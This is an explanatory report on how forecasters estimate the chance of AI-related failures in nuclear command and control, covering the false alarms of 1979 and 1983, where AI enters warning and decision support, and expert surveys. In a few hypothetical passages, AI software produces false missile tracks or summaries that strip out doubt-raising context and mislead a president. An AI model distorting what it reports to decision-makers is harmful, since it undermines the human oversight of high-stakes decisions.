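# Expert forecasts of AI-related failures in nuclear command: how the estimates are built and how far they can be trusted

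## Nuclear command systems, AI, and the basics of forecasting

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has some form of NC3. These systems have been partly automated for decades. The newer worry is that modern artificial intelligence, in the warning systems or in the intelligence that reaches a leader, could contribute to a false alarm or to a launch order based on one. Researchers have tried to estimate parts of this risk by asking nuclear specialists and people with strong forecasting records for probabilities. Judging those estimates requires knowing what the systems do, how much AI they contain and what such a forecast is.

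### From sensor to launch order

Most public accounts describe the American system, because the United States publishes far more about its system than the other nuclear powers do about theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, explains that the doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of exercising that authority. He lists five functions. Situation monitoring collects and assesses information about forces, possible targets and world events. Planning produces the war plans. Decision-making covers review and consultation before an order. Force management keeps weapons and crews maintained, trained and in place. Force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop.

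In a missile attack, the steps would happen quickly. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of rocket motors soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. Software turns the raw detections into tracks, and operators check them. In North America this happens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado, where officers judge how likely it is that the attack is real. If they do not dismiss the warning, officers bring the president into an emergency conference and describe the response options prepared in advance. The president may order one of them, or wait. An order goes out as a coded message, and the crews verify the code before they act.

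A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. A leader who wants the option to fire before the incoming warheads land, called launch-on-warning, therefore has minutes to decide. In other crises, a leader could have days or weeks.

Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson describe nuclear command systems as having an "always/never" mission in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and never otherwise. More than 250 programs serve that mission. Its two requirements conflict, because anything that makes a response faster and surer also leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

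### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live warning computer, and screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, found no sign of missiles, and stood the alert down within minutes.

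The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker that received data from a new network of early-warning satellites. His screens showed one American missile on its way, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. The probable cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

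Nobody launched anything on either day, and Petrov had no authority to launch; his job was to pass warnings up. Both incidents were still command failures, because a false warning of an attack reached people whose job was to act on it or report it. In both cases, somebody checked the warning against evidence from another source. AI software that merges every source into one display could remove that second source or make it seem less worth consulting.

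Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that decades of work on safety have made the old accidents and false alarms much harder to repeat, though still possible. His examples are mostly about the weapons themselves, such as explosives that do not go off by accident and missiles without liquid fuel. These are good reasons to expect fewer accidents in silos, but they have less bearing on the risk that a warning centre misreads its data. Vaddi also grants that AI may bring new ways to fail.

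### Where AI could enter

"AI" covers very different kinds of software in this field. Rule-based programs follow instructions that people wrote and give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, and even their designers cannot always explain a particular result. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text, images or sound.

The oldest use of AI in nuclear command is processing sensor data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, which human operators then validate. Machine learning could do more. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing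 in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a fault. Fault detection might have helped during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on a political and military situation that the software may not capture.

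Data fusion comes next in the chain. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD capability that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems. It lets operators assess threats faster, but they also come to depend on a single combined picture.

Vaddi imagines a decision-support system that detects an attack sooner, tracks which targets have already been destroyed and recommends options, which might give a president more time for a prudent choice. The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in February 2025 with some 30 people from the nuclear and AI policy community, who were less sure about the extra time. Some feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball adds that an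 algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative responses. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

Planning, which means drawing up those options in peacetime, leaves more time for checking, but it needs large amounts of reliable data about the adversary and the likely course of a war. Nobody has data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. In communications, AI could help verify that a message and its sender are genuine. In maintenance, it could predict which equipment will fail, and the workshop participants agreed that this use carried little risk.

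They also rated early warning as a lower-stakes use, at least where older AI only combines streams of data, and rated planning, targeting and decision support as higher-stakes. Their ranking makes sense if a human can check the output, but it fits poorly with history, since both of the false alarms above began in early warning.

Automated launch, the use of AI in nuclear command that most people picture first, has a partial precedent in the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. The system was designed to transmit a launch order even if an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts it kept a few duty officers in the launch chain. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a government a motive to automate despite the danger.

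Shanahan worries more about AI influencing decisions through routes that bypass the formal system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to write a routine summary. That summary might then feed into a larger assessment, which might reach a president who does not know that AI was involved. An adversary could also plant a faked video of a leader's statement during a crisis. Errors of this kind would be hard to trace afterwards and hard for forecasters to count.

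### What is publicly known in 2026

Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command, partly because they use the term "AI" differently. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The workshop participants had agreed a few months earlier that AI was already in parts of the American system, mainly in early warning and signals processing, and Mishra and Reiner take the same view. These claims are compatible if Shanahan means newer systems and the others include rule-based software and narrow tools that have been in service for years. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear from public reporting whether any NC3 system contains generative AI.

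The accounts from 2026 differ more in tone than in fact. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two military technology analysts, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office functions. Kimball wrote in September that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command. The same month, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams wrote that AI was already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Agahi, who is more specific about early warning, writes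 that American systems are semi-automated and still depend on people to interpret what they show, while the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would connect satellite, radar and other intelligence data.

Scharre and Depp better describe where the Pentagon is putting its effort. Williams is probably right about where the exposure lies, because the conventional uses that Scharre and Depp list are also ways for AI to affect a nuclear decision indirectly. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, as the workshop participants noted, and its modernization is at an early stage, both of which slow adoption. But the US is fairly clearly moving toward greater use of AI. Mishra and Reiner point out that the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 did not mention AI directly, whereas by 2025 US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces,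 openly said it would use AI to speed up human decision-making.

This evidence is incomplete. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military a well-kept secret, and there is less evidence on China and Russia than on the United States. Forecasters who estimate the risk from AI in nuclear command therefore have to guess how it is used now as well as how it will be used in the future.

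### The promise of human control

The best-known limit on AI in nuclear command dates from 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both acknowledged "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point about human control.

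Vaddi, who worked on arms control in that administration, would not call it an agreement. It is one sentence in two readouts of a meeting, and it neither defines control nor provides a way to check compliance. In 2022 the United States had committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* a president's nuclear decision as well as carrying it out, and Britain and France adopted versions of that commitment later that year. The Lima sentence is narrower and covers only the decision itself, so an AI system that produced a false track in a warning centre or a misleading summary for a president would not violate it.

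Some of the people behind the American policy wanted it to leave room for other uses of AI. Chris McGuire, who pressed for a commitment of this kind at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that a ban on AI throughout NC3 would be "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. He thinks the limit should apply to the decision to use the weapons. Williams doubts that this decision can be separated so cleanly from warning and detection, since it is unclear what human control means when people depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do without them. Formal commitments remain scarce. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but they have not formally renounced one.

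So the political statements mainly concern automated launch, which was probably already the least likely route. They should only slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the other routes.

### Probabilities from judgment

Most of the available estimates of the chance of a nuclear command failure come from judgmental forecasting, in which a person studies a question and states a probability. Forecasters rely on judgment because there are too few past failures to calculate the chance from records, as an insurer can for house fires. The probability expresses a degree of belief, so someone who gives an event a 2% chance should regard $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

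The studies draw on experts and superforecasters. An expert here is anyone with professional experience in nuclear weapons policy, regardless of their forecasting record. Superforecasters have top records in scored forecasting tournaments and may know little about nuclear weapons. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and called roughly the top 2% superforecasters.

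A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, meaning that the event has been judged to have happened or not under the question's written rules. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

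Squaring the error means that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90% to look decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. A record over many questions also shows calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gave 70% should have happened. A single question is weak evidence of anyone's skill, and a question about nuclear launch may keep resolving as "no" for decades.

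No published survey appears to have asked either group for the probability that AI causes a failure in nuclear command, but some have asked related questions. Some respondents have estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from any cause within a set number of years. This includes AI-related launches along with every other path to nuclear war, but excludes failures that people catch in time, as they did in 1979. Questions about mistaken launches are closer to the topic, although such launches can happen without AI. Forecasters have also estimated whether states will put AI into their command systems. Many of the failures at issue require this step, but it could easily happen without leading to a failure. In a conditional forecast, respondents assume that a development like this has happened and then estimate the chance of disaster. Comparing that with their ordinary estimate shows how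 much they think the development matters. Other analysts rely less on surveys and calculate a probability by multiplying the rate of past false alarms by the chance that each later safeguard fails.

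## Defining the failure and writing a question that can be settled

Before anyone can put a probability on an AI-related failure in nuclear command, someone has to write down what counts as one. Otherwise, forecasters who picture different events will give different numbers even if they agree about everything else. Most forecasting questions are easy to define. An election, for example, has a winner who is publicly announced. A failure in a warning centre is harder to define because it might last four minutes in a classified building, involve software that its own makers can't fully explain, and end with staff returning to their normal work.

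### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate detonations

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) sorts nuclear attacks by what leaders ordered and what they believed. In an accidental detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders. This group includes unauthorized launches, such as one by a rogue crew. In an inadvertent detonation, leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and fire what they take to be a counterattack. In a deliberate detonation, leaders decide to attack based on accurate information.

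If an American president had fired missiles in 1979 because of the training data on NORAD's screens, the launch would have been inadvertent by these definitions, because the president would have ordered it. Most people would have called it an accident. Other writers define the categories differently. Modern Diplomacy's *Assessing the Risks of Unintentional Nuclear War* (2025) puts computer malfunctions under accidental nuclear war, and *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats unauthorized and accidental risks separately. The summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners, describes the nuclear outcome that respondents fear most as "accidental". Yet 62% of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted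 warning as a top risk, and a launch on a false warning is inadvertent in Barrett's sense. A forecaster asked about "accidental nuclear war" with no definition might therefore leave out launches on a false warning, the route that matters most for AI, or might consider only those.

The classification also has a gap. Suppose an AI-written summary persuades a leader that an adversary is about to strike, and he strikes first. The attack was not deliberate, because his information was wrong, or inadvertent, because he did not think he was under attack yet. Barrett's later paper for RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, widened the idea to include conflicts that begin when a state misreads an event as a nuclear attack "or a provocation", which comes closer to covering this case.

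Automated launches can also be hard to classify. If a leader switches on a system like the Soviet Perimeter during a crisis and an earthquake sets it off, the launch seems accidental because nobody ordered it specifically. But the leader did tell the machine to fire under certain conditions, and the sensors wrongly indicated that those conditions held. A question writer could count this as an accident or not, as long as forecasters know which.

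### From failure to catastrophe

All three labels describe weapons going off, but a command failure can stop well short of that. It can also be the opposite of a false alarm. If an AI filter meant to remove interference from a radio channel deletes a genuine order, nuclear command has failed at the "always" half of its mission, even though no weapon has moved. A launch can also occur without a detonation, since a missile might fall into the sea with its warhead intact. And a detonation at a remote base could kill a few thousand people, which is far too few to count as a nuclear catastrophe in Open Nuclear Network's (2024) expert survey. The survey sets that threshold at more than 10 million deaths within five years.

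The estimate depends heavily on which event counts as the failure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI-related false alarm reaches a national leader in the next decade. She thinks the leader would launch one time in 100, that a launch would lead to a detonation nine times in ten, and that half of such detonations would grow into a war that kills more than 10 million people. Her probability of a catastrophe by this route is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.00045, or 0.045%. That is more than 200 times smaller than her probability of the alarm, so two newspapers could each quote one of these figures accurately and give readers opposite impressions of the risk.

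A definition of failure also needs a minimum severity, because sensors produce odd readings all the time. The alert levels in the American procedure, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, are natural options. When one sensor system detects a possible attack, operators investigate in a Missile Display Conference. If a second sensor system corroborates the signal, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the threat, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense. Setting the minimum at the lowest level would include many glitches that worry nobody, while setting it at the highest would exclude incidents that most people would want to count.

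### Deciding whether AI caused it

An AI-related command failure is a failure of NC3 to which an AI component contributed, whether or not a weapon launches. A lawyer might use a stricter test and count only failures that would not have happened without the AI. The looser test suits nuclear command better because a single warning passes through many people, but "contributed" still needs a more precise definition.

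Suppose a neural network, the kind of machine-learning software behind most modern AI, had mistaken the sunlight for missiles in the 1983 alarm, and the duty officer had rejected the warning. This would still be a command failure, as the original was. Otherwise, a forecaster could not record any failure until an actual launch. The incident should count if the alarm meets the minimum threshold, with a separate record that a person stopped it.

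Suppose instead that the software correctly reports one missile and gives a 20% chance that it is heading for the capital. The leader hears "missile" and "capital" and orders a launch. This is an inadvertent detonation and a command failure, but the mistake was the leader's. Under the but-for test, the AI's report would wrongly count as a contribution, because he would not have launched without it. The definition therefore has to require output that is false or misleading. Specialists in display design would reasonably object that a screen showing "missile" in large red letters and "20%" in small grey ones is itself faulty. One workable rule is that AI is not to blame if the same facts, shown on the older equipment, would probably have misled the same leader.

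An AI summary is a harder case. An intelligence report might say that an adversary's missile units have left their bases, probably for an annual exercise, and a language model might shorten this to say only that the units have left their bases. The shorter version is true, but it omits the probable reason, and after the summary has passed through three offices, a president reads that the adversary has dispersed its missiles. The software would pass a test that looks only for false statements, so the definition has to cover doubts the software removed as well as errors it added. But a tired human analyst might have cut the same clause, and it is very hard to establish afterwards what he would have written, especially if nobody kept the longer draft.

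Finally, a launch that involved AI might have happened without it. If a government has decided on war and uses AI to choose among targets, the attack is deliberate, and the AI took part in it without making the command system fail. In a different case, an AI tracker and an old radar both give false warnings in the same minute, and either one would have been enough to trigger the launch. The but-for test gives the absurd result that neither caused it, whereas both did under the contribution test. This is the best reason to prefer the contribution test, but that test gives higher probabilities and counts some failures that would still occur without AI. Estimating how much danger AI adds requires comparing the risk with and without it.

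Even with full access, investigators would struggle to establish whether AI caused a failure. They could rerun rule-based software to reproduce the failure, but a neural network might not repeat its decision (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). The government and the company that made the software would also have reasons to distort their accounts, since the government might want to protect its commanders and the company its product.

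### The 2022 forecasts for the United States and China

One project has published probabilities that bear directly on AI in nuclear command. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports on this partnership between the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and Metaculus, a website where people make predictions and build up scored records. The project aimed to find out which diplomatic measures might reduce nuclear risk between the United States and China.

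IST's staff first imagined worst-case scenarios and worked back to the trends that would have to converge to produce them. IST and Metaculus then turned those trends into questions, mostly looking about five years ahead. Nuclear and policy specialists supplied background, and a team of Metaculus Pro Forecasters, drawn from the top 2% of the site's thousands of competitors, estimated the probabilities. Wehsener and colleagues do not give the team's size. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) mentions a group of 13 for another nuclear forecasting project that year, so the estimates probably come from about a dozen people.

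The central question was whether each country would integrate an artificial neural network into its NC3 systems by 1 January 2028, according to credible public reporting as of 1 January 2038. The network had to be an "essential component", though it could work alongside older systems or have its results checked by them. It also had to serve one of the listed functions: planning or optimizing missile trajectories; selecting, prioritizing or optimizing targets; or de-noising, modulation or anti-jamming, which help get a clean signal through. AI used in wargames did not count.

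The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

Asking about neural networks rather than "AI" avoids confusion, since rule-based software has been in these systems for decades. Allowing ten extra years for evidence to come out is also sensible. But "essential" is an odd word for a component that an older system double-checks, because a part with a working backup is arguably not essential. The list of functions also omits attack warning, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 arose. A network that decides whether a track is a missile would count only if someone classed that as de-noising. NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from hundreds of sensors, does not obviously fit any item on the list, whatever software it runs on. The question could therefore resolve "Yes" because of a trajectory planner that makes no false alarm more likely, or "No" even if neural networks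 were used throughout the warning system.

### Integration multiplied by disclosure

The larger problem is the phrase "according to credible public reporting". The question resolves "Yes" only if a country integrates a neural network and the public learns of it. The probability of both is the probability of integration multiplied by the probability of disclosure given integration.

Wehsener and colleagues give one forecaster's reasoning as an example. The forecaster put integration at 60% and disclosure at 35% for the United States. For China, the figures were 70% and 15%.

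- United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, or 21%
- China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, or 10.5%

This forecaster thinks China is more likely to integrate a neural network, but gives the United States twice the probability. The team also generally expected integration to be more likely in China, because China had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems standing in the way. Yet the median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, so reading them as a ranking of which country is more likely to automate nuclear command reverses the team's opinion.

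Readers can't work out the team's estimates of integration from the medians alone. The American 20% would imply a 57% chance of integration if an integrated network had a 35% chance of being disclosed. The Chinese 15% would imply a 50% chance of integration if the chance of disclosure were 30%, and certain integration if it were 15%. Leaving aside mistaken press reports, integration and disclosure together can't be more likely than integration alone, so the team's typical estimate of integration must have been at least 20% for the United States and 15% for China, and was probably much higher for both.

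The eventual answer won't clear this up. Suppose no credible report about China has appeared by 2038. For the forecaster in the example, the chance of a secret integration was 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, and the chance of a "No" was 1 − 0.105 = 0.895. Dividing the first by the second gives a 66% chance that China integrated a neural network, so sixteen years of waiting would have lowered the estimate by only about four percentage points, from 70%. A "No" for the United States would be somewhat more informative, lowering the estimate from 60% to 49%.

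This also distorts scores. If China integrates a network and keeps it secret, the forecaster who said 10.5% gets a Brier score of about 0.011. A rival who gave China only a 5% chance of integrating one, and was certain that China would announce it, gets a better score of 0.0025 despite being wrong about both the integration and the secrecy.

The same trouble appeared elsewhere in the project. The team gave an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028, but its members generally thought that the real chance was higher and that the public might never hear of a test. Some suspected that the American and Chinese navies had already deployed armed uncrewed vessels, although no public report confirmed it. On a question about Chinese military action in contested territory, to which the team gave 27%, forecasters argued at length over how to treat the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers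 in the Galwan Valley. Public information did not establish where the fighting took place or whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. That clash killed twenty Indian soldiers and made news around the world, whereas a software fault in a warning centre would leave far less public evidence.

Another of the project's questions had a clearer rule for missing evidence. It asked whether China would abandon its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and the team put the probability at 5%. A Chinese first strike would count as abandoning the pledge unless strong evidence showed that the strike was not deliberate, as Barrett and colleagues define the word. So if a false AI warning led China to fire first, and the cause stayed secret, the question would resolve as though China had changed its policy. That resolution might be wrong, but forecasters at least know in advance how the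 question will resolve if evidence is missing.

### Later questions on public platforms

Wehsener and colleagues planned further questions on AI and NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has since held a scenario workshop with more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society figures, described in its *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), and has run the 2026 practitioner survey. Neither appears to have produced a probability for a command failure. No live public question about AI in NC3 seems to exist on Metaculus, Good Judgment (the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament work), the RAND Forecasting Initiative or the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts and superforecasters. The nearest questions are about official statements or much broader disasters.

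Three forecasting questions opened on Metaculus in November 2021. Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021) asked whether the American review would reserve for humans the decision to use nuclear weapons. Metaculus' *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize* (2021) and Metaculus' *By 2024, will a nuclear-armed state other than the US, Russia, or* (2021) asked the same about other governments. The Lima statement of November 2024 came too late to count toward any of them.

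These questions should have been easy to settle, because they concerned public statements. The American one resolved "Yes" in October 2022, on the day the review came out with its promise to keep a human in the loop. The question about other nuclear states resolved "No", although Britain and France had adopted versions of the same commitment in 2022. A strict reading would not justify the difference, because the American promise also committed only to involving humans, not to letting only humans decide. If the community can reach opposite answers on near-identical public statements, it will not do better with a classified incident report.

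On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked whether nuclear deterrence will no longer hold five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. Better submarine tracking could undermine deterrence without any failure in command, so the answer carries little information about NC3. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". That question is conditional on a catastrophe, and in the aftermath somebody would have to settle every puzzle about causes described above.

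The most recent figures come from LEAP and appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The definition covers an AI-related launch that hits a city, but not a repeat of the 1979 false alarm caused by a neural network, because nobody died.

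| Question | Latest published value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network in American NC3 by 2028, publicly known by 2038 (Wehsener and colleagues) | 20% | September 2022 |
| The same for China (Wehsener and colleagues) | 15% | September 2022 |
| US review reserves nuclear decisions for humans (Metaculus) | 78%, 41 forecasters | Resolved Yes, 27 October 2022 |
| Russia affirms this by 2024 (Metaculus) | 1%, 79 forecasters | Resolved No, 31 December 2023 |
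| Another nuclear state affirms this by 2024 (Metaculus) | 1%, 77 forecasters | Resolved No, 1 January 2024 |
| A global catastrophe, if one occurs, is due to AI failure (Tamay) | 35%, 368 forecasters | October 2024 |
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds five years after AGI (will_aldred) | 30%, 34 forecasters | 28 October 2025 |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | 19 May–10 June 2026 |

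The RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform has only a brief user proposal, *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), submitted in June 2025. It has a ten-year horizon and links to a news story, but it doesn't define "cause". The page shows 50% for each answer, but that is a starting value, not anyone's forecast.

Careful wording can also exclude events that many people would count. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The Forecasting Research Institute was right to apply its own rule, but many people who expected a restriction by 2030 would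 say that this was one.

### Letting a panel decide

When no public fact will settle a question, organizers sometimes ask a panel of experts to vote on what happened. This is attractive for AI in NC3 because panelists can weigh hints, leaks and budget documents that fall short of proof. But they have only the public record to work from unless they hold clearances, in which case they can't explain their votes.

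A panel also changes what the forecaster is predicting, from the event to the panel's vote. Suppose she is certain that an AI fault caused a false alarm, but expects only two of five panellists to agree. She should then give a very low probability that the panel will say "Yes". If organizers ask instead what share of the panel will vote "Yes", she should answer 40%, which is an expected share of votes and not a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has confused the two before, and the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records that it revised its report after a reader known as titotal identified an error in how it had framed a question of this type.

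Secrecy ultimately limits any panel. Vox asked US Strategic Command about its use of AI, and the command passed the request to the Pentagon, which did not reply. The military speaks freely about what it will not hand over to AI but says much less about what it has already handed over.

### A better question, and what it still misses

Here is a first draft of a question about the failure itself.

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will a machine-learning system contribute to a false warning of nuclear attack in any nuclear-armed state?

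- A false warning is a report that a nuclear attack is under way or imminent when it isn't. It must reach an American Threat Assessment Conference or the nearest equivalent in another country.
- Language models count as machine-learning systems. Rule-based software does not.
- The system contributes if it produces the false claim, or removes or plays down information that would have cast doubt on it, and somebody in the chain relies on the result. Nobody has to show that the warning would not have arisen anyway.
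- The evidence must be an official inquiry, a released government record or matching accounts from two people with direct knowledge, published by 31 December 2046. Otherwise the answer is "No".
- Forecasters give two numbers: the chance that the event happens, and the chance that the evidence appears if it does.

The rules handle most of the hard cases reasonably well. A correct warning does not count, even if a leader misreads it. The AI summary that dropped the reference to an exercise counts if it led officials to believe that an attack was imminent. A false alarm also counts if a neural network and an old radar both raise it.

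The draft question does less well when tested against past false alarms. The 1979 alarm would qualify as an event and fail only because no machine learning was involved. Petrov's alarm would not count even if a neural network had raised it, because he dismissed it before it reached anything like a Threat Assessment Conference. It is the most famous false alarm, so the question should cover it. The simplest fix is to also count any warning that the system marks as highly reliable and a duty officer then has to overrule. This would include Petrov's case but exclude the routine alerts that operators clear every week.

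The 1983 incident also shows the limits of waiting for evidence, since it stayed secret until the 1990s and might have stayed secret for good if the Soviet Union had survived. Even in the United States, the public record of lesser alarms is thin. The frequencies that Barrett and colleagues used for their risk model cover only 1977 to 1983. In practice, a question about all nuclear-armed states would be settled mostly with evidence from the more open ones.

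The draft deliberately leaves out some failures that are not false warnings, such as an AI filter deleting a genuine order or a bad list of options pushing a president towards a larger strike. Adding them would broaden the question and make arguments over causes much worse, so they would be better as separate questions.

The most useful change is to ask for two numbers, the probability of the event and the probability that it would be disclosed if it happened, because this separates the forecaster's view of the danger from her view of government secrecy. If she puts the event at 10% and disclosure at 20%, the scorable probability is 2%. If 2046 passes without evidence, her 10% ought to fall only to about 8%, since 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.082. Policymakers want the 10% figure, which very likely still can't ever be scored, so they have to judge it by the forecaster's knowledge of nuclear command or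 her record on other questions.

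## What experts and superforecasters estimate

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Among other things, the experts estimated the chance that leaders fire nuclear weapons in the false belief that they are under attack. This is the closest any expert estimate comes to the chance of an AI-related command failure.

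### Who took part

The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy, in countries including India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They asked each person for a probability of catastrophe, the scenarios behind it and the events that might sharply raise or lower it by 2030. They used the transcripts to list cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates and on which experts probably disagreed. The cruxes formed the core of a first survey, which ran from March to May 2024. A second survey, from June to August, covered policies that might reduce the risk.

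To find experts, the team emailed 514 people and advertised through professional organizations. It also asked prospective participants to name two people who largely agreed with them about nuclear risk and two who largely disagreed, a sensible precaution against a one-sided sample. Experts needed five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. Another 41 participants, all superforecasters, also completed it. All but three of these 151 people also completed the second survey.

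Another 401 members of the public answered a shortened version. The institute had recruited them for earlier studies through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and similar topics, so they are a useful comparison group but not a cross-section of Americans.

The median participant reported spending nine hours on the two surveys, about 7.5 for experts and 13 for superforecasters. Everyone who finished both received $250, plus $50 an hour for up to ten hours beyond the first five. The average payment was $525, with prizes to follow for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. Nine hours is enough to look up past incidents and think through several scenarios, which respondents to an ordinary opinion poll rarely do.

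The bigger weakness is that the survey almost entirely missed the people who know most about how Russian and Chinese warning centres operate in practice. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few participants had direct experience of Russia, China or either Korea. The survey was available only in English. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and only a minority had served in government. They were also fairly young (40% were between 20 and 34), but this probably matters less, because neither age nor years of experience made a significant difference to their forecasts of catastrophe.

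### The chance of a catastrophe by 2045

On the main question, the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. The threshold for a catastrophe was 10 million deaths.

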